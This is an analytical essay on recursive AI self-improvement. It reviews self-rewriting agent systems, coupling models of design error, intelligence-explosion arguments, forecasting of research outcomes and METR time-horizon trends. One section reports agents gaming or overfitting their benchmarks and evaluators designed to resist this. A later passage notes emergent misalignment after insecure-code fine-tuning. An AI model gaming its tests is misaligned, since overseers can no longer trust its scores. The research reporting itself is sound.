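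Some of these targets were also unusually easy to change without side effects. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable. The multiplication rule affects how the work is divided but not the answer. In McNerney and colleagues' model, the coupling d is close to 1. AlphaEvolve can also handle changes that involve several parts. It altered the optimiser, starting weights and loss of a search program over 15 mutations to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. Solutions to that problem could be tested quickly and exactly, but a new training recipe for a large model can't be.

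A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system had taken two days to find better rules for managing stored data, a task that had previously taken people months. It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes. These gains were on different targets, so they don't show whether repeated work on one target brings diminishing returns.

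### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the loop to the agent that does the editing. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. An agent selected as a parent studies the record of its own test, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. Every agent in the archive has some chance of selection, but the system favours those that score well and have few working children.

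Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit files more precisely, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) put the cost of this kind of search at more than $22,000 in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*.

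To find out which parts of the system mattered, the team removed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores here are for the smaller set of tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

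When the original agent made all the edits, progress tapered off early, so improved agents seem to be better at improving agents. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests its lead there was not just luck.

The archive matters because a worse agent can have better descendants. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A search that always edited the best agent so far would have abandoned this line. The archive helps with local optima by keeping many agents available to edit, without any knowledge of which will lead to better ones.

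### An agent's score and its descendants' success

In two systems whose agents rewrite their own code, an agent's programming score only weakly predicted how well its descendants did, even though rewriting code is itself a programming task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) studied the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a similar system in which an agent edits its entire codebase (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). For each agent, it compared the score that the system used to choose parents with the best score among the agent's descendants. The correlations were 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' success.

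Biologists face a similar question about evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce helpful variation. Two equally fit organisms can differ in how easily their descendants adapt. Likewise, two agents may solve the same number of tasks on a test of present performance even though one has cleanly separated tools that are easy to extend and the other has a tangle of special cases.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is

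clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 and 27. Agent B solves 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. A's clade, meaning A and its children, has solved 81 of 180 tasks, or 45%, and B's has solved 93, or 52%. The system would tend to pick B as the next parent, even though A itself scored higher. Clade scores correlated with the later success of descendants at 0.63 to 0.78 when agents with more test results were given more weight.

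Noise may partly explain the weak correlation for individual scores, since a score of 50% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. Agents with more descendants also have more chances to produce a high scorer. But clade scores are useful even if noise is the main reason for the weak correlation, because they combine many more test results.

This method rewards evolvability, which natural selection rarely does directly. But the system has to build and test children before it can identify a promising parent, and even then it doesn't show what made the parent's code easier to improve.

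One comparison started three self-rewriting systems from the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After up to 800 task evaluations, SICA reached 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7%. Each score is only two tasks higher than the one before. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's saving in computing time is clearer, since it used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

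### Successors in 2026

The original Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the procedure that turns test records into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. The new system did about as well as the original on Polyglot, a programming benchmark. The difference was larger outside programming. After learning to improve agents that review papers and design rewards for robots, the system could also improve agents that grade mathematics solutions, a task on which the starting version had a median improvement of zero after 50 attempts.

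Some of the early gains were trivial, since the first agent scored zero partly because it wrote its answers in the wrong format. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, tried to give the proposer better evidence. Earlier systems usually show it one failed attempt. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. A simple model explains why this should help. An agent has L parts, of which d are wrong, and each task needs k particular parts to be right. The chance of solving a task is then about

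((L − d) / L)^k

If 10 of an agent's 100 parts are faulty, the agent solves about 35% of tasks that need ten parts. If only one of the ten parts a failed task needs is faulty, an editor who sees just that failure and guesses at random picks the faulty part 10% of the time. If a comparison with a successful agent rules out eight of the ten, the chance rises to 50%.

In this model, finding the fault gets harder as each task depends on more parts, but not as the whole program grows. But the model assumes that each part can be fixed independently, so it leaves out the coupling between parts that makes repairs cause new faults. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not capture the full complexity of real scaffolds.

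Their system used 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. It raised a fixed model's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, reduces the cost of testing. A second language model compares the code of a new agent with that of up to ten earlier ones and predicts which is better, and SIFT tests the most promising agents first. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. SIFT reached 35% on the full Polyglot set in 30 steps, for about $150. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% in 80 steps, but it used a different model to write the edits.

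### Where improvement levels off

The published runs are short, and they differ in their models and tests. The last column of this table shows what share of the starting agent's failures the best agent no longer made:

| System and test | Length of search | First score | Best score | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench | 80 edits | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Darwin, Polyglot | 80 edits | 14.2% | 30.7% | 19% |
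| Huxley, SWE-bench (500 tasks) | 8,000 evaluations | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 80 edits | 8.4% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 24 edits | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| Mendel, Polyglot (60 tasks) | 24 edits | 50.8% | 93.2% | 86% |
| SIFT, Polyglot | 30 steps | 14.2% | 35.1% | 24% |

There is no common number of steps after which improvement stops. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run used ten times as many evaluations as its short run and gained about half as many points (8.2 versus 16.7). But the long run started from a better agent and used a larger set of tasks, so the two runs don't form a single improvement curve.

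Gains level off more clearly when an agent revises its answers instead of its scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. But programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern, so the researchers don't settle on a cause.

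One likely cause of flattening is that none of the self-editing agents in the table change the model's weights. A better scaffold can help a model use its abilities, but probably only up to some limit. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best SWE-bench agent, the score rose to 59.5% with no further edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite a training script and train a new model, but the team left this for later because of the computation it would take. AlphaEvolve has shortened Gemini's training, but people still decide when and how to train the next Gemini.

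A ceiling set by the model would exist even if every edit were as easy as the first, so it is not a cost of complexity. A program at that ceiling resembles an organism already close to its optimum. Someone could test for such a ceiling by keeping the scaffold and replacing the model.

Progress can also appear to slow because scores are approaching the test's maximum. At 93.2% on Polyglot, the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent had only 6.8 points left to gain, so another 24 edits could add at most 0.28 points each on average, compared with 1.8 points each for the first 24. The curve has to flatten even if the agents continue to improve in ways that Polyglot does not measure. This flattening isn't a cost of complexity either, and a harder test would reveal any further improvement.

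Gaming the test has the opposite effect at first, because the score rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. A milder form is overfitting, in which an agent improves at one set of tasks but not in general. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine developed for Polyglot gained 27 points on that benchmark, but its score on the harder SWE-bench Pro fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent raised its SWE-bench Pro score to 26.7%, so overfitting is not inevitable.

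Some developers try to prevent this by changing how they test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluators along with the agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) explains that this is because a fixed test may not stay valid as agents improve. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) adds that the evaluator stays frozen while it scores an agent. If scores level off because agents have exhausted the tricks for one test, the plateau is due to a fault in the measurement rather than a cost of complexity.

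Growing code is the explanation that would count as a cost of complexity. Later edits can break each new feature, and coding agents tend to let their programs become untidy. If this makes a given kind of edit less likely to help, complexity slows the system's improvement much as it slows adaptation in Orr's organisms. SICA may have run into a related problem. After 360 evaluations on SWE-bench, its requests repeatedly became too long for the language model to read, and it could not modify itself any further. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the code or the accompanying records had grown too long, and a model that can read more text at once would at least postpone the problem.

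A direct test would be to add the same new features to an early agent and a late one, using the same model to write the edits, and count how often each feature works and how often it breaks something else. If the late agent did worse, researchers could add the features to a tidied version of its code to see whether coupling was responsible. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run, 51% of agents could still edit code, but that figure is an average over the whole run, so it doesn't show whether failures became more common as the code grew. The archive preserves the earlier versions, so researchers could still run this test.

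## Whether foresight can grow as fast as complexity

Self-rewriting agents have to test nearly every edit because their language models can only partly predict what an edit will do. Better predictions would make much of this testing unnecessary. But if the parts of larger systems depend more on each other, each change can go wrong in more ways. Foresight would then avoid the cost of complexity only if predictions improved fast enough to offset this added difficulty as systems grow.

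### How accurate foresight has to be

Suppose a change touches k couplings and the designer misjudges each of them with probability e. If a single mistake is enough to spoil the change, and the mistakes are independent, the change works with probability

(1 − e)^k

| Couplings touched (k) | Chance of success, e = 1% | Chance of success, e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
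| 1,000 | 4 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 5 in 100,000 |

When e is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on e multiplied by k. If changes involve ten times as many couplings, the designer's error rate has to fall to a tenth of its previous value to keep the same chance of success.

A designer's mistakes are rarely independent, which makes a change more likely to work. One false belief about a component can spoil every prediction that relies on it. If each false belief spoils ten predictions, a change that involves 1,000 couplings has only 100 separate chances to go wrong. At an average error rate of 1% per coupling, the change works 37% of the time, compared with 0.004% if the mistakes were independent. When it fails, it has at least ten faults.

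Testing helps even more. At 1,000 couplings and a 1% error rate, a designer who makes the whole change at once, tests it, and undoes it if it fails needs about 23,000 attempts on average. Splitting the change into ten steps of 100 couplings, and testing each step before starting the next, cuts the average to about 27. But some changes can't be split, because nothing works until all the parts are in place.

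A designer can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. At a 1% error rate, the change with 1,000 couplings starts with about ten mistakes. Suppose tests reveal all of them, but each repair touches ten other couplings, with the same error rate. The first ten repairs then cause about one new mistake, and the designer finishes after about 11 repairs. If each repair touches 100 couplings, it causes one new mistake on average, so the expected number of mistakes never falls, as in Smith and Eppinger's model of rework.

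With good tests, the designer therefore doesn't need an error rate as low as 1/k. The number of mistakes that get past the tests has to stay small, and that number is k times the error rate e times the share of mistakes the tests miss.

### Why evolution may be a poor guide

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the outcome depends on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI's improved abilities help it improve itself further. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. This doubled the reactor's output every two minutes, but the reaction would have died out if the number had been below 1. Misjudged changes lower an AI's return because the work put into them produces no improvement.

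Yudkowsky thinks evolution's slowness is weak evidence about this return. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% usually disappears, and if it survives, it takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. An engineer can adopt a 3% improvement as soon as it passes a test. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are rare, whereas an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards. Yudkowsky therefore expects every level of intelligence to be easier for engineers to reach than it was for natural selection.

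Yudkowsky also argues that if brains had become much harder to improve as they became more sophisticated, progress among our ancestors should have slowed. But going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and brain size grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. He acknowledges that stronger selection for intelligence could have hidden some slowdown. But the gains per mutation cannot have become tiny, because mutations with tiny advantages hardly ever spread.

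This is evidence against a severe cost of complexity in brains, but it comes from a single lineage and extends only to the human level. Human brains also look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, so evolution may have scaled up an existing design without having to change many coupled parts.

Even if engineering is always easier than evolution, its difficulty could still rise steeply as systems grow more complex. Yudkowsky considers a case in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. He calls it improbable because nothing we have observed suggests such an irregular curve. The error-rate formula gives a possible reason for such a curve. A designer with a 1% error rate usually succeeds with changes that touch ten couplings, but almost never with untested changes that touch 1,000. Foresight could therefore give engineers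 a much larger lead over evolution on simple systems than on complicated ones.

### When each mind designs the next

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that an AI that is twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard to design. Suppose the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, and a human team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but this raises the achievable intelligence only by a factor of √2. Its successor is therefore about 41% more intelligent, the next one improves by about 19%, and the series levels off at an intelligence of 4.

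In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern quotes an earlier version of the post, in which the successor was only 70% as intelligent as its designer, a factor of 1/√2 rather than √2. Gwern objected that this made no sense, since an AI could always make a successor as intelligent as itself by copying its own software.

The corrected model depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power p, the same calculation gives these results:

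| Exponent (p) | Improvement by the first AI's successor | Final intelligence, with the human team as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 41% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 8 |
| 1.1 | 88% | about 2,000 |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |

Naam concludes that a takeoff won't happen unless difficulty grows linearly or almost linearly. But with an exponent of 1.1, the series levels off at about 2,000 times the team's intelligence, which most people would probably still call a takeoff. Nobody has measured the exponent, and it is unclear what being 2,000 times as intelligent would mean.

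Gwern's stronger objection is that the model gives every generation the same amount of computation. Suppose instead that design work is proportional to intelligence multiplied by computing power, and that computing power doubles each generation. Intelligence then also doubles each generation, even with an exponent of 2, and the model predicts steady growth as long as computing power keeps growing.

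Naam also points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This feedback loop helped double chip power at regular intervals, but the intervals did not shrink. The example fits the version with growing resources, in which keeping a constant pace takes more and more work.

### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far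 more on research.

Thorstad argues that employing AI researchers would not solve this, because easy discoveries are scarce no matter who does the research. Foresight would help researchers find the remaining ideas sooner, but it would not replace the easy ones already found. Ideas could run out this way even if changes never had side effects, so this is a case of diminishing returns rather than a cost of complexity.

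There may also be bottlenecks. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast but the rest cannot speed up, the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. An AI that perfectly predicted the results of experiments could skip most of them, but it would still have to wait for the final training run.

Science seems to gain very little from additional scientists, but Yudkowsky attributes much of this to bureaucracy and to people's inability to copy skills or thoughts directly to one another. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves, although the test was not fair because he could read the team's discussions. If human organisation causes part of the fall in research productivity, AIs doing research might avoid that part. The drug and semiconductor figures don't show how large that part is,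 because they only compare total research effort with results.

The critics also disagree about how much small gains matter. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Gwern replies that a modest lead on such measures can be decisive. A chess program rated 476 points above the best human player should win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

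Small gains in foresight accumulate in the same way. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of success from 37% to 61% for a change that touches 100 couplings. For a change that touches 1,000, it multiplies the chance by about 150, although the chance would still be under 1%. Better foresight therefore helps proportionally more in highly coupled systems.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers supported that claim by arguing that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 in Naam's model. He cited the large difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when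 easy discoveries were still plentiful. His objection is a good reason not to assume that the exponent stays at 1, but it doesn't show how quickly the exponent rises. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats an explosion, a limited speed-up and gains that quickly fizzle out as possible results of the same self-improvement process. Which one happens depends on numbers that can't be derived from these arguments, including how well designers can predict the results of their own experiments.

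### Forecasting training runs

Overall loss is the easiest result to forecast. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 showed that predictions of loss can stay accurate over a large increase in scale.

Forecasts of particular abilities are less reliable. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. A small model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so it will probably fail every problem on a 100-problem test. A larger model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though each step improved gradually. A developer who measured the steps separately would have seen it coming, but they would have needed to know in advance which steps matter.

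*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models forecast training runs already under way. The models received the first 20% of each of 682 real runs, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest. A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means the forecast was no better than assuming the curve stays at its last value.

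The best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, barely ahead of the 0.62 from a statistical method that uses only the curve. On the noisier rewards of reinforcement learning, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the strongest model's lead came from reading the experiment's description and code. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65 on loss curves but 0.31 on sparsely recorded runs from hobbyists and other outside developers. No method could reliably predict which runs would fail.

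In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the models understood the effect of a code change. They trained runs in which the change took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves gave no sign of it. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time was right for only 46% of pairs. The models showed foresight here, but the experiment covered only a few known changes in one set of runs.

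These forecasts already save compute. In several sets of pretraining runs, Zhao and colleagues continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. This gave results nearly as good as the best run in each set, with 33.5% to 42.6% less training than continuing the runs that were ahead. Showing the models related runs also cut their errors on loss curves by 39%. Developers can therefore improve forecasts by keeping good records, but few related runs exist for a new kind of system.

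### Predicting which ideas will work

Rejecting a bad idea before starting a run would save more compute. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had worked better, and let it look up earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it chose correctly 77% of the time.

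Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if the model chose the correct idea both times, so independent guesses would have scored 25%.

The trained system scored 64.4% on 45 pairs about language models, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five human experts, a difference of seven pairs. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen. Human researchers do not set a high standard here, so AI could match their foresight and still be wrong about a third of the time.

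Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got 77.1% accuracy from a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, using the same strict scoring. The model was about 85% accurate when one idea was clearly better but only 71% accurate when the results were close. Lower accuracy on close results could become a problem as a technology matures, because the remaining improvements are likely to be smaller and harder to tell apart. On ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, none of their trained models reached 50%.

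Newer models can also estimate the size of an effect. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning tasks. They meant half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score after reading the code and the proposed change:

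| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction right | Share of the best idea's gain from the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column assumes that predictions and results follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, Claude Opus 5.5 choosing from 1,000 ideas would do about as well as a perfect forecaster choosing from about 50. Screening more ideas therefore helps much less than one would expect from the number screened, unless the predictions improve too.

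All five models underestimated large effects, so they might miss the rare idea that matters most. They also could not replace testing. If the best model had an 82% chance of correctly predicting the direction of each idea's effect, and a developer adopted ten separate ideas without testing them, the chance that all ten predictions were right would be only 14%.

Accuracy also varied between tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 explained 94% of the variation on the task of recognising abusive comments, but 39% on identifying dog breeds. More reasoning improved its overall R² from 0.35 to 0.49, which suggests that foresight grows with the forecaster's effort and ability. However, all eight tasks came from old online competitions and are tiny compared with training a leading model. A useful experiment would have the same forecaster predict the effects of the same ideas at several model sizes.

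Some error would remain even with a perfect understanding of the idea. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, points out that programmers can correctly implement the same description in subtly different ways. This seems to matter little when the description is precise. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result with both models.

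Some developers now use predictions in place of experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) describes WMRL, which trains research agents on predicted results. This saves the resources needed to run each experiment, but an agent trained this way could learn to propose ideas that the predictor overrates.

### Overall performance and side effects

Nearly all these studies measure how well models predict one overall result. Wen and colleagues, for example, count an idea as better if it wins on most benchmarks, even if it wins on four and does badly on a fifth. A developer who adopted that idea might still damage an ability that users need.

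As a system grows, its average performance can become more predictable while its list of side effects becomes less predictable. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question on a test correctly, independently of the others. Its score will typically fall within about 4 percentage points of 80% on a test with 100 questions, and within 0.4 points on one with 10,000, because chance variations on individual questions tend to cancel out. Now suppose a change has an independent 1% chance of damaging each of the model's abilities. If the model has 100 abilities, the change leaves all of them intact 37% of the time. If it has 10,000, that practically never happens.

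Experience fits this pattern. Developers can forecast a large model's loss, but the low loss of a model fine-tuned on insecure code did not indicate its emergent misalignment. In the sensor system, some changes also spread between areas with no recorded link.

Developers don't have to foresee every side effect, since many are harmless and tests will find others. But testing 10,000 abilities takes more work than testing 100, and a developer can only test for problems that someone has thought of. Better forecasts of overall performance do not remove this limit.

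### Interpretability as foresight

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network produces its answers. If developers knew which features and connections a change would affect, they could predict its side effects instead of discovering them through tests.

If developers understood the same percentage of couplings as networks grew, their changes would fail more often, because the number of couplings they didn't understand would also grow. Suppose they never misjudge the couplings they understand and misjudge 1% of the rest. If a change touches 1,000 couplings and they understand 90% of them, 100 remain uncertain and the change has a 37% chance of working. If it touches 10,000, they have to understand 99% for the same chance of success.

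In *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, Erden (2025) argues that current neural networks are too opaque for ordinary engineering. Most engineered products consist of parts that people can examine and modify separately. A network has a vast number of finely tuned parameters and little internal structure, and explanations of how it works mostly come after training. Erden concludes that developers cannot reliably modify a network's components or combine them with established knowledge.

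Wang and colleagues, and later Ustaomeroglu and Qu, found features that largely control emergent misalignment, so Erden goes too far in calling the networks totally incomprehensible. But both teams already knew which side effect to look for. Li and colleagues came closer to foresight, because their measurements before fine-tuning partly predicted which prompts would get harmful answers afterwards. Such predictions are useful for deciding what to test but too weak to replace the tests.

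The most complete explanations come from simpler networks, such as Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models. Erden argues that ordinary networks are opaque partly because they lack modular structure. If networks were built from separate, understandable parts, each change would affect fewer couplings and developers would misjudge fewer of them. Weight-sparse models have some of this structure, but they need far more compute than ordinary models and are hard to keep interpretable as they grow.

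## What the measured pace of AI progress shows

If coupling made AI systems much harder to improve, progress across the field should eventually slow. Recent measurements show AI improving faster than it did in 2024. But speed alone can't show whether coupling has this effect, because developers also put far more into research than they did then.

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. More revenue means more money for compute, and AI models now do part of the research. Suppose a company's software doubles in quality every year, but the first doubling takes 100 person-years of research, the second 200 and the third 400. The pace is steady even though each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.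 Improvement per unit of research effort is therefore a better test than pace of whether progress is getting harder.

### Returns to software research

Economists describe this with a growth equation. In its simplest form it is

dS/dt = a × R × S^(1 − 1/r)

where S is the level of software, R is the research effort per month and a is a constant. S doubles when the same compute achieves twice as much. For a given effort, the percentage growth in S falls as S rises, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The solution is

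S ∝ (cumulative research)^r

so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a fuller version in which research effort combines labour with compute for experiments. This gives r = λα/β, where β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, α is the weight of labour relative to compute, and λ is below 1 when researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

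The value of r matters most once AI does all the research, because better software then means more research labour. Suppose the AI's work per month is proportional to S, and cumulative research so far is 100 units. If r = 2, each doubling of the software multiplies the cumulative research required by 1.41, so the first doubling takes another 41 units and the second another 59. The second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the first, but the AI now works twice as fast, so it takes only 71% as long.

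If r = 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple for each doubling. The first doubling needs 300 more units and the second needs 1,200. The AI works twice as fast during the second doubling but has four times as much research to do, so it takes twice as long.

These are the results for several values of r when the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First five doublings |
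|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 32 years | 49 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 8 years | 15.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 0.8 months | 14 months |

Automated research accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, the research slows but never stops. Naam's series of minds, by contrast, levelled off because each mind did a fixed amount of work on its successor.

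In McNerney and colleagues' model, cost after t attempts is proportional to t^(−1/(γd)). If performance is the inverse of cost and each attempt takes the same research effort, r equals 1/(γd), so tighter coupling lowers r. With γ = 1, r is 1 for a technology with independent parts and 0.25 when each change affects four parts. An r above 1 would therefore suggest that AI software is only loosely coupled, or that the model's assumption of fresh random draws does not fit it.

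### Estimates of r

When research effort grows exponentially, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to run a network with a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 30 months, r would have been 2, and if it had doubled every 10 months, r would have been 0.67.

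Eth and Davidson compared several such measures with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted the evidence for limited compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter over time. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also estimate about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate after full automation, at least initially.

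This range includes both a rapid explosion and a severe slowdown. The two papers both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent. Counting researchers is also a crude measure of effort, because it ignores how good they are and how much compute they have.

Even if r starts above 1, it may not stay there. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a limit, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. Their model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, r would fall below 1 and progress would start to slow after only five or six doublings.

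Falling research productivity does not imply a low r, as Thorstad's example of semiconductors shows. If chips doubled in power every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort had to grow eighteenfold to keep up that pace, which is about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5. Chips did not set off an explosion because people did most of the research, and the number of researchers did not grow in step with chip power.

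### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

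This growth amounts to a falling error rate. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, a one-hour horizon corresponds to 0.69 failures per hour and a 27-hour horizon to 0.026. A designer's error rate would have to fall similarly to keep up with growing coupling, but a longer task doesn't necessarily involve more coupling.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

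However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes older progress look faster than it was. It matters less for progress since March 2025, because horizons were already above 30 minutes by then.

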